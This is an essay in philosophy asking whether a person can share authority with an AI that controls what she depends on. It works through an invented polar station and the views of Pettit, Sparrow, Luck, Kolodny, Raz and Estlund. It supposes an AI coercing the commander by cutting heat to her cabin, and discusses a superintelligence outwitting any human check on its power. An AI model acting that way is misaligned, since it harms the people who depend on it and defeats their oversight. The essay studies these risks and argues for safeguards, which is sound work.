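# Human-AI hybrid agency and power asymmetry: can an AI that controls what a person depends on share authority with her?

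## The question and the terms it turns on

Human-AI hybrid agency is the idea that a person and an AI system can work so closely that the pair counts as a single agent, a "hybrid agent", whose decisions belong to neither of them alone. A power asymmetry arises in such a pair when the AI reasons faster than the person, has more information, or runs the systems she needs to live and work. Philosophers, sociologists and AI researchers disagree about whether the two then share authority or whether the AI, or whoever controls it, holds that authority alone.

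In this invented example, Ana commands a polar research station through an eight-month winter in which no aircraft can land. An AI runs the heat, power, water and communications. The programme that owns the station installed the AI and wrote the standing orders, which require Ana and the AI to make all major decisions jointly. Ana's crew can work manual controls without the AI, but these can keep one hut warm for only ten days.

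The isolation in this example is realistic, but the AI and the ten-day limit are invented. NSF, the US science agency that manages the Amundsen-Scott station at the South Pole, resupplies it only between November and mid-February. The Antarctic Sun, the US Antarctic programme's news site, described a winter crew of 48 people there settling in for nine months without a flight. The crew ran the station themselves and had an emergency power plant.

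The question matters in 2026 because people already give a great deal of work to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour. Before June, the agents' total was still smaller than the humans'. People there still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, although agents now account for most of the working time.

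### Two asymmetries

Ana is at a disadvantage to the AI in two ways, and at her station they occur together. The AI has far more processing capacity than she does. It reads every sensor at once and can compare a thousand heating schedules while she reads one. It also controls the infrastructure, including where the heat goes.

Either disadvantage can occur without the other. If the AI only gave advice and Ana's crew worked the valves, the AI would have the same advantage over her in understanding the boilers, but it could not turn one off. Electricity grids offer a real example. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes a US national laboratory and Amazon Web Services testing AI tools that could help grid operators make decisions, such as how to arrange power shutoffs during wildfires. The stated aim is to support human oversight, and the operators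 still control the switches.

A system can control what a person depends on without knowing more than she does, and this kind of control requires no intelligence. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024), a philosopher's account of how AI is used to exercise power, mentions a leased car that a "smart contract" (a program that carries out an agreement's terms automatically) disables when the driver misses a payment. The driver may understand the program perfectly well and still be unable to drive to work. A crude timer on the boiler-room door would have the same sort of control over Ana.

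Distinguishing the gap in knowledge from Ana's dependence on the AI matters because what reduces one may not reduce the other. Clearer explanations, more time to think or a second adviser would narrow the gap in knowledge, but the AI would still control the boilers. A bigger fuel store and a better hut would make Ana less dependent on the AI without helping her understand its forecasts.

The asymmetries do reinforce each other, however, through autonomy. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a set of capacities that come in degrees: representing the surroundings, pursuing goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all of these without outside control. The last capacity is autonomy, and people grant it to machines because machines act quickly. A driverless car that had to consult a human before swerving would be useless in an emergency.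 But Chai and Railton point out that autonomy comes with less human control or oversight. If a pipe starts to freeze at three in the morning, the station's AI has to reroute the heat before anyone is awake, so the programme that bought it for its speed has also given it control of the pipes.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, a person can have control at one level and lack it at another. Ana may choose which experiments continue through the winter without having any say in how the AI balances the boilers that keep them running. Chin and colleagues also argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, as Ana would if the station's AI broke down in July.

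### Five terms

Authority is a right to decide that gives others a reason to comply. It differs from the mere ability to make them comply, which an armed robber has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) also distinguishes it from "de facto" authority, which a state has when it keeps order and people generally obey because many of them think it has the right to rule, whether or not it does. On most accounts, authority in the first sense gives a person reason to follow an order because of who issued it, whatever it tells her to do (within limits).

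Two further distinctions from the same entry matter at the station. A theoretical authority, such as a doctor giving a diagnosis, supplies reasons to believe something, while a practical authority supplies reasons to act. When the AI forecasts that a boiler will fail by Thursday, Ana has a reason to believe the forecast, but that doesn't settle whether she has a reason to obey if the AI then orders her to evacuate the laboratory. The entry also distinguishes being justified in enforcing a decision from having the power to impose duties on others by issuing one. The AI might be fully justified in shutting a leaking valve by itself even if Ana has no duty to obey it in anything. A recognised right to make a decision (formal authority) can also be separate from effective control over which decision is made (real authority).

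Power over someone is the ability to affect her prospects, options, beliefs or desires. The AI can let Ana's cabin go cold, shut down the laboratory she wants to use, and choose which readings appear on her screen. Lazar measures such power by its degree, scope and concentration, and the AI's power is high on all three. Its choices can be a matter of life and death, they affect most of what Ana does in a day, and a single system holds the same power over everyone in the building. The AI has this power even when it does not use it, and some philosophers call it domination when a person lives under such power without controlling it.

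Power of this kind can do good and still lack authority. In Lazar's example, Google and Apple built the Bluetooth protocol that COVID-19 contact-tracing apps depended on, and so decided for whole populations how to weigh privacy against public health. They may have weighed the two correctly, but Lazar objects that the decision belonged to public health authorities. He also gives a rough test for when a machine, rather than the people behind it, has power. The machine must be able to substantially affect someone, it must be able to do otherwise, and no other agent can effectively control it. Whether the AI at the station passes depends on how much control the programme at home keeps over it.

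Dependence means needing what another party supplies, with no good alternative source. The standard analysis is a sociologist's. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, proposed that A's dependence on B rises with how much A has invested in goals that B can help or hinder, and falls with how easily A could reach those goals elsewhere, counting the cost of going elsewhere. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and then set the power of each party equal to the dependence of the other:

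$$P_{ab} = D_{ba}, \qquad P_{ba} = D_{ab}$$

Here $P_{ab}$ is the power of A over B, and $D_{ba}$ is the dependence of B on A. Let A be the AI and B be Ana. Her need for heat is extreme, and her only other source is a hut that stays warm for ten days, so $D_{ba}$ is very high and so is the AI's power over her. When aircraft can land again, she needs heat just as much but can leave, so the AI's power drops even though the AI has not changed. Emerson's main point is that power belongs to the relation and is not a trait of either party.

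The second equation runs the other way. If the AI needs human hands to replace a worn pump, Ana has some power over it. Emerson had people and groups in mind, so extending his scheme to an AI means treating it as having goals that she can help or hinder. Two related words will be useful. Leverage is the ability to withhold something the other party needs, or to impose a cost on it, and Ana's control of the spare parts might give her some. A fallback is what a person can still live or work on if the arrangement with the AI ends. Ana's is the hut. (Emerson himself used "authority" for power that a group's norms have made legitimate, which is closer to the de facto sense than to the one adopted here.)

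Joint action is two or more parties doing something together, not just side by side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher John Searle. In one version, people scattered around a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. In the other, the same people make the same movements as dancers performing a piece. Only the dancers are acting together, and Searle located the difference in their intentions, each of which refers to what "we" are doing. Michael Bratman, another philosopher, adds that the participants must intend their detailed plans to fit together. If two people both intend to paint the house, but one intends to paint it all green and the other all purple, they do not yet share an intention to paint it.

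Accounts like these require an AI to have a fairly rich mental life, but Salomone-Sehr's requires less. On his view, people act together when their activities conform to a plan and the plan helps explain why they conform. They don't need interlocking mental states. Ana and the AI therefore act together if they close the laboratory wing under one plan, with Ana draining the pipes while the AI cuts the heat. If the AI cuts the heat and Ana just puts on a coat, they are not acting together, because no plan covers both actions.

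Consent is voluntary, informed permission that makes an act acceptable when it would otherwise wrong the person giving permission. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, says it releases other people from duties they would otherwise owe. Medical ethics has worked out the conditions for consent in most detail, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists them as adequate information, voluntariness and the capacity to decide. The AI does not wrong Ana by rationing the heat in her cabin if she agreed to the rationing before the winter, understood the terms, chose freely and was fit to decide.

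### What "sharing authority" can mean

Ana's standing orders use the word "jointly" without defining it. Sharing authority could mean that both parties have a recognised say, that both can affect the outcome, or that each can check the other. Suppose fuel runs low in midwinter, the AI proposes to close the laboratory wing, and Ana wants to keep it open.

A recognised say depends on the rules. She has one because the orders require her agreement, and she would still have it if the AI wrote the list of options, supplied the only fuel forecast and carried out whatever the two of them decided.

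Affecting the outcome is a matter of fact, and it seems too weak on its own to count as shared authority. A mechanic who happens to mention a cracked fuel tank may change the decision without having any right to a vote, and even the weather can affect the outcome without having any authority. Still, a say that never influenced anything would be empty.

A check is the ability to stop the other party, or at least to make it reconsider. The less expert party can have one, as in medicine, where a single patient can veto an intervention that many physicians recommend. Her veto holds because treating her against her will can expose them to a legal claim for battery. Ana's refusal also needs backing. The AI's design might make it yield when she says no, or the programme at home might overrule it, if she can get a message out through the communications, which the AI also runs. If neither happens,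 she has whatever leverage she can find and ten days in the hut. The AI's check on Ana needs no such backing, because she cannot keep the laboratory open if it stops heating the wing.

These meanings are worth separating because people who seem to disagree about Ana may only be using different ones. One person can conclude from the standing orders that she shares authority, and another can conclude from the ten days that she doesn't, without contradicting each other.

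### The views and the disputes

Five views lead to different conclusions about the station. On the first, unchecked power is domination, however kind the AI is. On the second, an AI can earn authority through better judgment. On the third, acting together is a way of sharing authority. On the fourth, authority belongs to whoever controls the AI. On the fifth, the person and the AI share authority only while each needs the other. The views differ on who really decides when the AI knows more, whether someone who depends on an AI can consent to its power over her, and whether being able to stop or leave is enough.

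## The view that unchecked power is domination, however kind

The Romans called a master's power over a slave *dominatio*, and they considered the slave unfree however much latitude the master gave. Republicanism, in the philosophical sense, extends that judgment beyond slavery. It holds that a person is free only if nobody has unchecked power over what she does. Philip Pettit has done the most to revive the idea, and his *Domination and Subordination* (2026) defends it against a recent critic. If he is right, Ana could get her way all winter and still share no authority with the AI.

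### Freedom without a doorkeeper

Philosophers writing on AI tend to quote the definition of domination from Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997). One agent dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

Interference covers more than force. Pettit includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. The AI at the station could do them all. For example, it could penalise Ana for keeping the laboratory open by cutting the heat to her cabin until she closed it.

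Power is arbitrary when its holder can use it more or less at will and nothing forces the holder to respect the other person's interests as she sees them. Calling power arbitrary does not judge how the holder uses it. Interference does not dominate a person who controls it. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, gives the example of a drinker who hands a friend the key to the alcohol cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only on a day's notice. The friend restricts the drinker's choices but does not dominate the drinker, who set the terms.

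The last condition limits the complaint to choices that matter. Pettit means the basic liberties of a society, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and managing one's own affairs. These presumably cover where Ana sleeps, whom she writes to and how she spends her working day.

Pettit argues in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* that a power nobody uses can still make someone unfree. Thomas Hobbes held that a person is free if nothing stops her from doing what she wants. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison, and concluded that freedom requires every door to be open, including those a person has no wish to use. Pettit adds that if a doorkeeper can shut any of the open doors, a person walks through only because the doorkeeper lets her. He calls this standby control. On Berlin's account she could make herself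 free by charming the doorkeeper, which seems to Pettit as absurd as becoming free by learning to like prison.

The kind master is a doorkeeper of this sort, and so is an employer who could fire a worker for her politics and never does. A government taxes and punishes people whether they like it or not, but Pettit thinks it can do so without dominating them if citizens can effectively contest its decisions in the courts, the media or the streets. They need some control over its power, and its good intentions don't give them that.

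Pettit proposes the "eyeball test" for how much protection is enough: people should be able to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference because of anyone's power to interfere. Since the test depends on whether there is good reason for fear, a brave person who defies a master able to ruin her still fails it, while a timid person doesn't fail just because she fears people who have no power over her. People can pass without being perfectly insulated from others. Domination comes in degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and a person can be dominated even if nobody has total power over her.

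### Sparrow's argument about friendly AI

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that if computers ever got control, people might be lucky enough to be their pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, treats that outcome as the best people could hope for. Many researchers who worry about superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually every field) hope to make it friendly, so that it keeps serving human interests. Sparrow uses Pettit's account to argue that people would be unfree even if those researchers succeeded.

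Sparrow argues that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, because it could interfere in almost any human choice. One objection is that a friendly superintelligence would interfere only when that served people's interests, so its power would not be arbitrary. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, because power that happens to follow people's interests leaves them free only if they could resist it when it stopped doing so.

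Sparrow argues that an AI that simply asked people what they want and carried it out, like a civil service with no policies of its own, would still fall short of what republicans require. He grants that the idea has some merit, since people can use AI as a tool for their own goals. But republicans want power to be "hostage to reason", which means that a government must listen to its citizens and justify itself to them, and that they must be able to check it if it fails to convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it. A friendly AI could listen patiently, but according to the literature on superintelligence, it could also outwit any human attempt to limit its power, so people would have no way to check it.

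The hardest case for Sparrow is an AI that would never want to harm anyone, which he admits pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He answers that people would still live at its mercy, because it could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if the AI were unable to act against them, presumably because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to. Sparrow worries that an AI with such limits on its desires may not be a genuine agent, that people probably could not impose the limits on a superintelligence, and that if they did, they would permanently fix its idea of their interests, including any mistakes in it.

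This answer is weaker than the rest of the argument, because it moves quickly from what an AI will never want to what it could do if it wanted to. Pettit's own position is less strict. According to Simpson, Pettit accepts a check inside the powerful party's own mind as long as it is disabling, in the way a phobia is. Suppose the station's AI were incapable of cutting the heat to an occupied room, as some people are incapable of picking up a spider. It would then lack that power, and Ana would not need to fear its use. This would depend on whether the incapacity was real and on who could remove it.

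Sparrow concludes that if research might lead to superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do it at all. OpenAI's leaders partly agree in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026). They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future, and like Sparrow, they warn that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control. However, they propose limiting AI's capability and intend to keep building AI.

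The argument applies to Ana's AI even if it isn't superintelligent, because the ice and the ten-day hut protect its power as well as cleverness could. Suppose the AI is as kind as anyone could wish. Whenever it disagrees with Ana about the laboratory, it explains its reasons once and then gives way, and by August she has won every dispute. The standing orders call these decisions joint, but on the republican view Ana and the AI don't share authority, however often it gives way. It could have ended any of the disputes by closing a valve, so she made the decisions only with its permission.

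Some philosophers doubt that software can be a master. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms have no will, so rule by algorithm might leave people less dominated than rule by officials. Pettit's definitions suggest a different answer for the station. He counts a system as an agent if it can reliably bring about a goal in varying circumstances, guided by how it represents them, and he adds that an agent must be aware of a power in order to dominate with it. A timer on the boiler-room door meets neither condition. An AI that plans the heating for the whole winter and keeps track of what it could switch off seems to meet both, at least if keeping track is enough for awareness. If it doesn't meet them, Ana is no freer, because the people who can direct it may dominate her through it. Sparks and Jayaram also want safeguards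 against algorithms that merely transmit their creators' will.

### Luck's reply

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts most of this and resists the conclusion. He lays Sparrow's argument out in steps:

1. Freedom is something we should want.
2. Wanting freedom commits us to wanting no dominator of any kind.
3. Wanting no dominator commits us to not wanting a friendly superintelligence, since it would be one.

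So we should not want such an AI to exist. Luck then replaces the AI with God, using the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne infers that such a being is also perfectly good, because it knows which action is best and nothing irrational can divert it.

Sparrow's reasons apply to God almost unchanged. God's goodness gives people no control over what God does. They could not overthrow God and could hardly look God in the eye as an equal. Sparrow's doubt about whether a being with fixed limits on its desires can be an agent seems weaker here, because a perfectly good being cannot want to do wrong, yet few people conclude that God is not an agent. So anyone who would like God to exist, whether or not they believe God does, has to reject one of the premises, and Luck rejects the first.

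Luck argues for this with two imagined futures. In both, humanity builds a friendly superintelligence, transforms itself with the resulting technology, becomes decadent and decides to attack any alien civilisation that might one day threaten its luxury. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against those interests, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second AI is clearly the better one to have, even though it dominates humanity.

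Luck concludes that we should want optimal freedom, not maximal freedom. People are optimally free when they have as much freedom as possible while something can still overrule them, but would do so only if it was right. Luck finds a parallel in parenthood. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argued in 2021 that removing parents' power to interfere arbitrarily with their children would sacrifice adequate care and intimacy, which matter more. She still thinks parents should have the "least dominating child-rearing arrangement" that they can manage.

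Luck accepts that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not, and he uses the parallel with children only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. He does not claim that a friendly superintelligence would be good, and he is not confident that one would be the right kind of agent to dominate anybody.

Luck grants the republican that the friendly AI dominates people and makes them less free, but he thinks the loss may be worth it. He could be right. Sparrow himself allows that in some circumstances people might have to agree to become an AI's pets. However, a power can be worth living under without being shared by the people who live under it. If the AI overruled Ana for excellent reasons and saved the crew, they would be lucky to have it, but she would still have had no part in the decision.

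The two futures also leave out a third, in which people restrain themselves in advance. While still sane, humanity could authorise the AI to block wars of aggression, on terms that people had set and could change only slowly, much as the drinker gave away the key. Republicans have their own reason to want such a restraint, because the aliens can suffer domination too. Luck could reply that a corrupt enough humanity would wait out the delay and then lift the restraint. That seems true, and it is the real drawback of the republican position, since people who can remove a check will sometimes remove it at the worst moment. The drawback of Luck's position is that nobody can tell beforehand whether a dominator will act only for the right reasons or merely believes that it will, and if it turns out to be wrong, the people under it have no way to correct it.

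When applied to the station, Gheaus's standard supports the republican more than it supports Luck. It lets parents keep the power that good care requires, but keeping the crew warm does not require that the AI alone control the boilers. If the hut had a second set of valves and a larger fuel store, Ana would be just as warm and the AI would have much less power over her.

The comparison with God is harder to answer. A republican might say that people can choose whether to build an AI and can't choose whether God exists, but Luck asked what we should want, and we can want things we can't choose. To be consistent, a republican should probably accept that a person who values freedom in Pettit's sense has some reason to hope there is no God, and add that other reasons may outweigh it.

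### Whether anyone could ever be free

Another objection is that the republican standard condemns everybody. Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could interfere together but none of whom could do so alone. In one version, one master is eager to interfere and the other two refuse, so the slave clearly depends on the goodwill of those two. In another version, all three are benevolent. Two masters, rather than one, would now have to change their minds before any interference could happen, but the slave still has reason to keep the masters happy, and nothing outside their own wills protects the slave. Simpson argues that if unexercised power is enough for domination in the first version, it is also enough in the second.

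Everyone who lives among other people is in the second version. Ana's crew could band together tomorrow and lock her in a storeroom, and they could have done so before the programme installed any AI. The usual remedy is a state that protects individuals, but citizens strong enough to check the state are also strong enough to band together against any one of them. Simpson concludes that republican freedom is impossible.

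Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, presses the same objection in *The Pecking Order* (2023), and Pettit answers it by separating two kinds of possibility. It may be possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with someone, or it may be possible *that* such an agent will one day come into being. In the first case, someone has power over her now. The second is not domination, though it gives her reason to worry in proportion to how likely it is. People who might band together are not yet an agent. In Pettit's example, hostile racists in a café dominate a customer if each of them knows that the rest would back him up in telling the customer to leave. Without that knowledge, they do not yet have power over the customer, though they could come to have it.

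Pettit also distinguishes groups that can make plans from groups that can only carry out plans they already have. A town council can work out a response to almost any situation. The lifeguards it hires only have drills for particular emergencies, such as a swimmer caught in a current or one with cramp. Pettit thinks that citizens checking their government are like the lifeguards. They can use elections, courts and protests, but none of these gives them a way to act together against a single neighbour. Similarly, drivers avoid collisions by following the rules of the road together, but this doesn't enable them to mount a joint attack on cyclists.

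The reply works well for crowds of strangers but is less convincing for small groups whose members know one another. Their lack of a shared plan may be due only to their decency, which was not supposed to count as protection against domination. In Simpson's example, everyone in an Indian village has given up caste prejudice, so a Dalit man can now draw water from the common well without fear. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, suggests solving this problem with the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke's account, on which the ability to interfere is domination only if it rests on a robust asymmetry of power, of the kind that lasting social structures produce.

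None of this helps the station's AI. The crew might come to have power over Ana, but the AI has it now, because it already exists, can plan, and has controlled the boilers since before the last aircraft left.

### Whether the real complaint is about inferiority

Kolodny has a further criticism, which would entirely change the diagnosis of Ana's case. Kolodny (2023) argues that the complaint behind much of our political thinking is about one person standing below another. *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (Kolodny 2025) calls the concern with domination an "unstable amalgam" of two others: that people should have protection from invasion, and that none should rank beneath others in a social hierarchy. He thinks the word "domination" names nothing beyond what these two concerns cover.

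In Kolodny's account, only natural individuals can be superior or inferior to one another. He has institutions in mind, but his account implies that a machine, like a committee, could not be Ana's superior. If the machine froze her out of her cabin, she could complain of invasion. Any complaint about rank would have to be against the people behind the machine, just as Kolodny traces a state's power to the officials who act in its name. If there were no such people, she would have no complaint about rank, even though the machine controlled her heat.

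Pettit replies that freedom from domination and freedom from inferiority are different ideals, and that Kolodny has not shown his to be the better reading of the shared examples. Slavery is wrong in many ways, so one philosopher can take it to illustrate domination and another inferiority. Pettit also argues that words like "master" and "despot" refer to someone with power over others, not mainly to someone of high rank, though high rank tends to follow once everyone knows about the power.

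Pettit's best argument comes from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. As he reads Kolodny, one person's greater power puts another in an inferior position only if the stronger party uses or welcomes it, or the weaker one submits to it. On that view, a Torvald who was full of goodwill, and even regretted his legal powers, would solve Nora's problem without any change in the law. Nora could also solve it by refusing to feel afraid or grateful, and she would be partly to blame if she failed to. Pettit finds it much more plausible that Nora needs different laws.

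The argument applies easily to the station. Suppose the AI takes no satisfaction in its position, Ana feels neither fear nor gratitude, and nothing in their dealings looks like a hierarchy. She would still have ten days if the AI changed its mind in July. That dependence seems objectionable whatever anyone feels about it, and Kolodny may partly agree, since he grants that subjection to an "alien power" can be objectionable. He is more convincing when he insists that somebody look for the people behind the machine.

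### What a republican would need to see

Pettit's account of how citizens can control a state adapts fairly well to a polar station. He wants citizens to have three kinds of control. Disciplinary control limits what those in power can do, through fixed rules, separate bodies that check one another, and a requirement to give reasons that everyone can accept as relevant. Contestatory control lets people find out what the government is doing and challenge it. Selectional control gives them a say in who governs.

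At the station, the first would mean limits that the AI cannot alter, and probably a second system, outside its control, to heat the living quarters. For the second, Ana would need fuel gauges she could read herself, a radio the AI does not run, and someone at the other end with the authority to reverse the AI's decisions. For the third, she and the crew would need a say in choosing the system before the winter, and a way to replace it if it went wrong. Letting the programme at home direct the AI would not be enough if Ana could not influence the programme, because she would still be subject to unchecked power, held by people farther away.

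Ana would not win every argument under these arrangements. Under Pettit's second test, people on the losing side of a public decision should have good reason to put the result down to "tough luck" and not to a hostile or indifferent will. If the laboratory closes after a process that Ana helped to set up, on figures she could check and after an appeal she could make, she can be disappointed without having been overpowered. She would not have to approve every valve adjustment either. The AI could still reroute the heat at three in the morning without waking her, provided she had agreed to the rules for doing so and could change them, just as the drinker could always ask for the key.

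On this view, Ana could share authority with an AI that is much better than she is at running a station, if the programme rebuilt the station first. Sparrow's argument implies that even then she could not share authority with a superintelligence. Every safeguard on the list works only if the AI cannot get round it, and he doubts that people could build a safeguard that a superintelligence could not get round.

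## The view that better judgment can earn an AI authority

While republicans ask who can check the AI, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks in *The Problem of Authority* what could justify a person in subjecting her will to someone else's. His answer, the "service conception" of authority, is that she may have a duty to obey when obeying helps her do what she already had reason to do. If he is right, an AI that judges better than Ana could have a right to give her orders, at least on some subjects. This is a stronger claim than Luck's, which was only that a friendly AI's domination might be worth the loss of freedom.

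### Raz's conditions

Under Raz's dependence thesis, an authority should base its orders on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. If the AI tells Ana to close the laboratory wing, it should do so because the crew need the fuel, or because of something else that matters to them, and not to improve next year's budget. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, notes that an authority may still sometimes act on administrative needs of its own, as long as it acts mainly on its subjects' reasons.

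The normal justification thesis is the test of whether someone has authority. The AI passes it on a given subject if Ana would better comply with the reasons that apply to her anyway by trying to follow its orders than by trying to work out those reasons herself. She does not have to understand how it reached an order.

According to the pre-emption thesis, an order replaces the reasons it was meant to settle. Raz compared this to a court's verdict, after which the parties cannot bring the same case again. If the AI has already weighed Ana's experiments against the fuel, she should not weigh them again when the order arrives. An order excludes reasons, even weighty ones, only within the authority's jurisdiction. An order about fuel doesn't affect Ana's reasons for being gentle with a homesick mechanic.

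Raz added that for some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, traces this "independence condition" to the value of autonomy, because people partly make their own lives by choosing their projects and relationships. Under this condition, the AI would have no authority over whether Ana leaves her husband, even if it could predict better than she could whether leaving would make her happier.

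Placani doubts that people can always apply this condition, because the value of choosing for oneself and the value of choosing well may have no common scale. This worry is fair in borderline cases, such as which experiment Ana should spend her winter on, but it does not apply to the timing of the boiler valves, which nobody regards as part of shaping her own life.

### What the numbers prove

Suppose Ana and the AI each answer a long run of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pump will last another week. Ana is right 80% of the time and the AI 95%. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. Four things can happen:

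| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana right** | 76% | 4% |
| **Ana wrong** | 19% | 1% |

They disagree when exactly one of them is right, which is 23% of the time. The AI is right in 19 of every 23 disagreements, or about 83%. If $p$ is Ana's accuracy and $a$ is the AI's, then

$$P(\text{AI right} \mid \text{they disagree}) = \frac{a(1-p)}{a(1-p) + p(1-a)}$$

which is more than half whenever the AI is the more accurate of the two.

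If Ana always defers, she acts on the right answer 95% of the time. If she overrides the AI at every disagreement, she is right only in the top row of the table, which puts her back at 80%, her accuracy without the AI. Overriding half the disagreements at random would leave her at 87.5%. The best argument for pre-emption is that a person who reopens the question whenever her own opinion differs loses the accuracy she could have gained from the better judge.

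Even if Ana's and the AI's errors are not independent, the AI will be right in at least 80% of their disagreements, as long as her overall accuracy stays at 80% and the AI's at 95%. But shared errors, such as those from reading the same faulty gauge, make their agreement less reassuring. When they agree, they are both wrong in 1 of every 77 cases if their errors are independent, and in 5 of every 85 if Ana shares every one of the AI's errors.

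But the numbers are stronger evidence for usually deferring than for always deferring. If the AI reports that the kitchen is at minus ten while Ana is standing in it comfortably in her shirtsleeves, she should trust what she feels. If she overrode the AI in only three cases out of a hundred and was right in two of them, she would be right 96% of the time, which is better than the AI alone. Raz could reply that a case with a broken sensor is outside the AI's jurisdiction, but Ana would then need to judge where that jurisdiction ends. The averages also count all mistakes equally. If the AI's rare mistakes are the ones that burst pipes, she might reasonably prefer her own more frequent but less damaging ones.

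So Ana has a good reason to defer to the AI, but it does not follow that the AI may command her. She can get the whole improvement by asking for its opinion and acting on it. An order adds something only where advice would fail, such as when eight people must drain the pipes in a fixed sequence and each would otherwise follow their own hunch. It also does not follow that the AI should control her heat, because she would reach 95% just as well if it printed its answers and the crew worked the valves. The AI's speed may be a separate reason to give it some of the valves, but that control would need its own limits.

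### The AI as trustee

Some critics of Raz object that his test cannot explain anyone's standing to impose duties on other people. Fox-Decent (2014), in *Fiduciary Authority and the Service Conception*, answers them by adding a fiduciary relationship, in which a trustee or guardian holds power over someone's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. On this account, someone who has the power to give orders has it for certain reasons, and the duty to respect those reasons when using it explains the authority. According to *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory*, jurists in public law have used trusteeship, agency and guardianship for centuries to explain the authority of officials.

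A fiduciary's beneficiaries need not have chosen it. However, as Tony Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out, the arrangement must remain revocable. (Whether Ana could revoke anything in July is a question about her fallback.)

Ana and the AI could share authority without deciding anything together if each had authority over different subjects, as in a trusteeship. A trustee who manages a child's inheritance can sell the shares but cannot choose the child's friends. Similarly, the AI could hold the boilers, pumps and fuel in trust for the crew, and would have to account for what it did with them, while Ana made the final decisions about the research and the people.

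At a station where everything runs on fuel, though, authority over fuel is hard to separate from authority over other subjects. A trustee that can ration fuel as it thinks best can close the laboratory, and so decide about the research as well. To prevent this, the programme would have to fix some allocations before the winter. For example, it could guarantee the laboratory a share of the fuel and let the AI decide only how best to deliver the heat.

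Fox-Decent's explanation also requires a trustee that can owe duties. If the AI cannot, the trustee is presumably the programme, and the AI is a tool the programme uses to do its job.

### Why an expert is not yet a boss

According to *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), advocates of rule by the knowers usually begin by claiming that political questions have true answers and that only a few people know them. They then assume that if both claims are true, those people should rule. Many democrats deny one of the first two claims. In *Democratic Authority*, David Estlund (2007) grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but he rejects the last step, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. Even in medicine, where patients do what doctors tell them, Estlund thinks a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's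 consent and not from the doctor's expertise.

The argument needs a principle that connects knowledge to the right to rule. Estlund considers the obvious one, that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws, in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of a debate about whether economists should have more say over policy. Under that principle, we would only need to know whether Catholics were correct to know whether they had a right to rule, and if they were powerful enough, only they would have to decide that they were correct. Estlund proposes instead that expertise can justify authority only if a wide range of reasonable people, excluding the crazy and the vicious, could accept the claim to expertise.

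He also gives a reason why sensible people might hold back. Researchers can control for race, class, gender and religion, but nobody knows that the list is complete, so educated voters may still share some other trait that skews their moral judgment. Ana's crew could have the same doubt about the AI. It scored 95% on questions somebody thought to ask, and forecasts about pumps might never reveal a habit of valuing equipment above people.

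Estlund does allow that there can be legitimate bosses, and he explains in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that his question sometimes has a satisfactory answer. His answer for democracy relies on procedure. A jury's verdict binds the jailer even when it is mistaken, partly because trials are fairly good at telling the guilty from the innocent. A democratic law can bind people in the same way, even if some expert would have written a better one. By the same reasoning, a decision that Ana and the AI reach through a sound joint procedure might bind them both, even though the AI would be right more often on its own.

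This is a serious objection to anyone who moves straight from 95% to a right to command. It does less damage to Raz, because his normal justification thesis supplies the missing principle, connecting better judgment to authority through the benefit to the person who obeys. The dispute is then about whether that principle is true. *The Role of Authority* argues against Raz that being able to play an authority's role is not enough to have authority. To justify the authority of a chef, a teacher or a parent, one has to justify the practice that contains the role. A brilliant cook who has no position in a kitchen can't give its staff orders, even if the food would be better if they obeyed.

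*Authority and Expertise* (Viehoff 2016) distinguishes between two possibilities. People might have a duty to obey experts because they are experts, or experts might be the right people to fill an office whose authority comes from somewhere else. A station needs a commander because the crew have to act in concert, and whoever holds the post has its authority, even if someone else on the ice would do the job better. Viehoff does not think expertise gives anyone a claim to such a post, but he sees nothing wrong with considering expertise when choosing who will hold it. The programme could therefore appoint the AI as duty engineer because it is right 95% of the time. The AI's authority would come from the appointment, and it would lose that authority if the programme gave the post to someone else, even if it were still as accurate.

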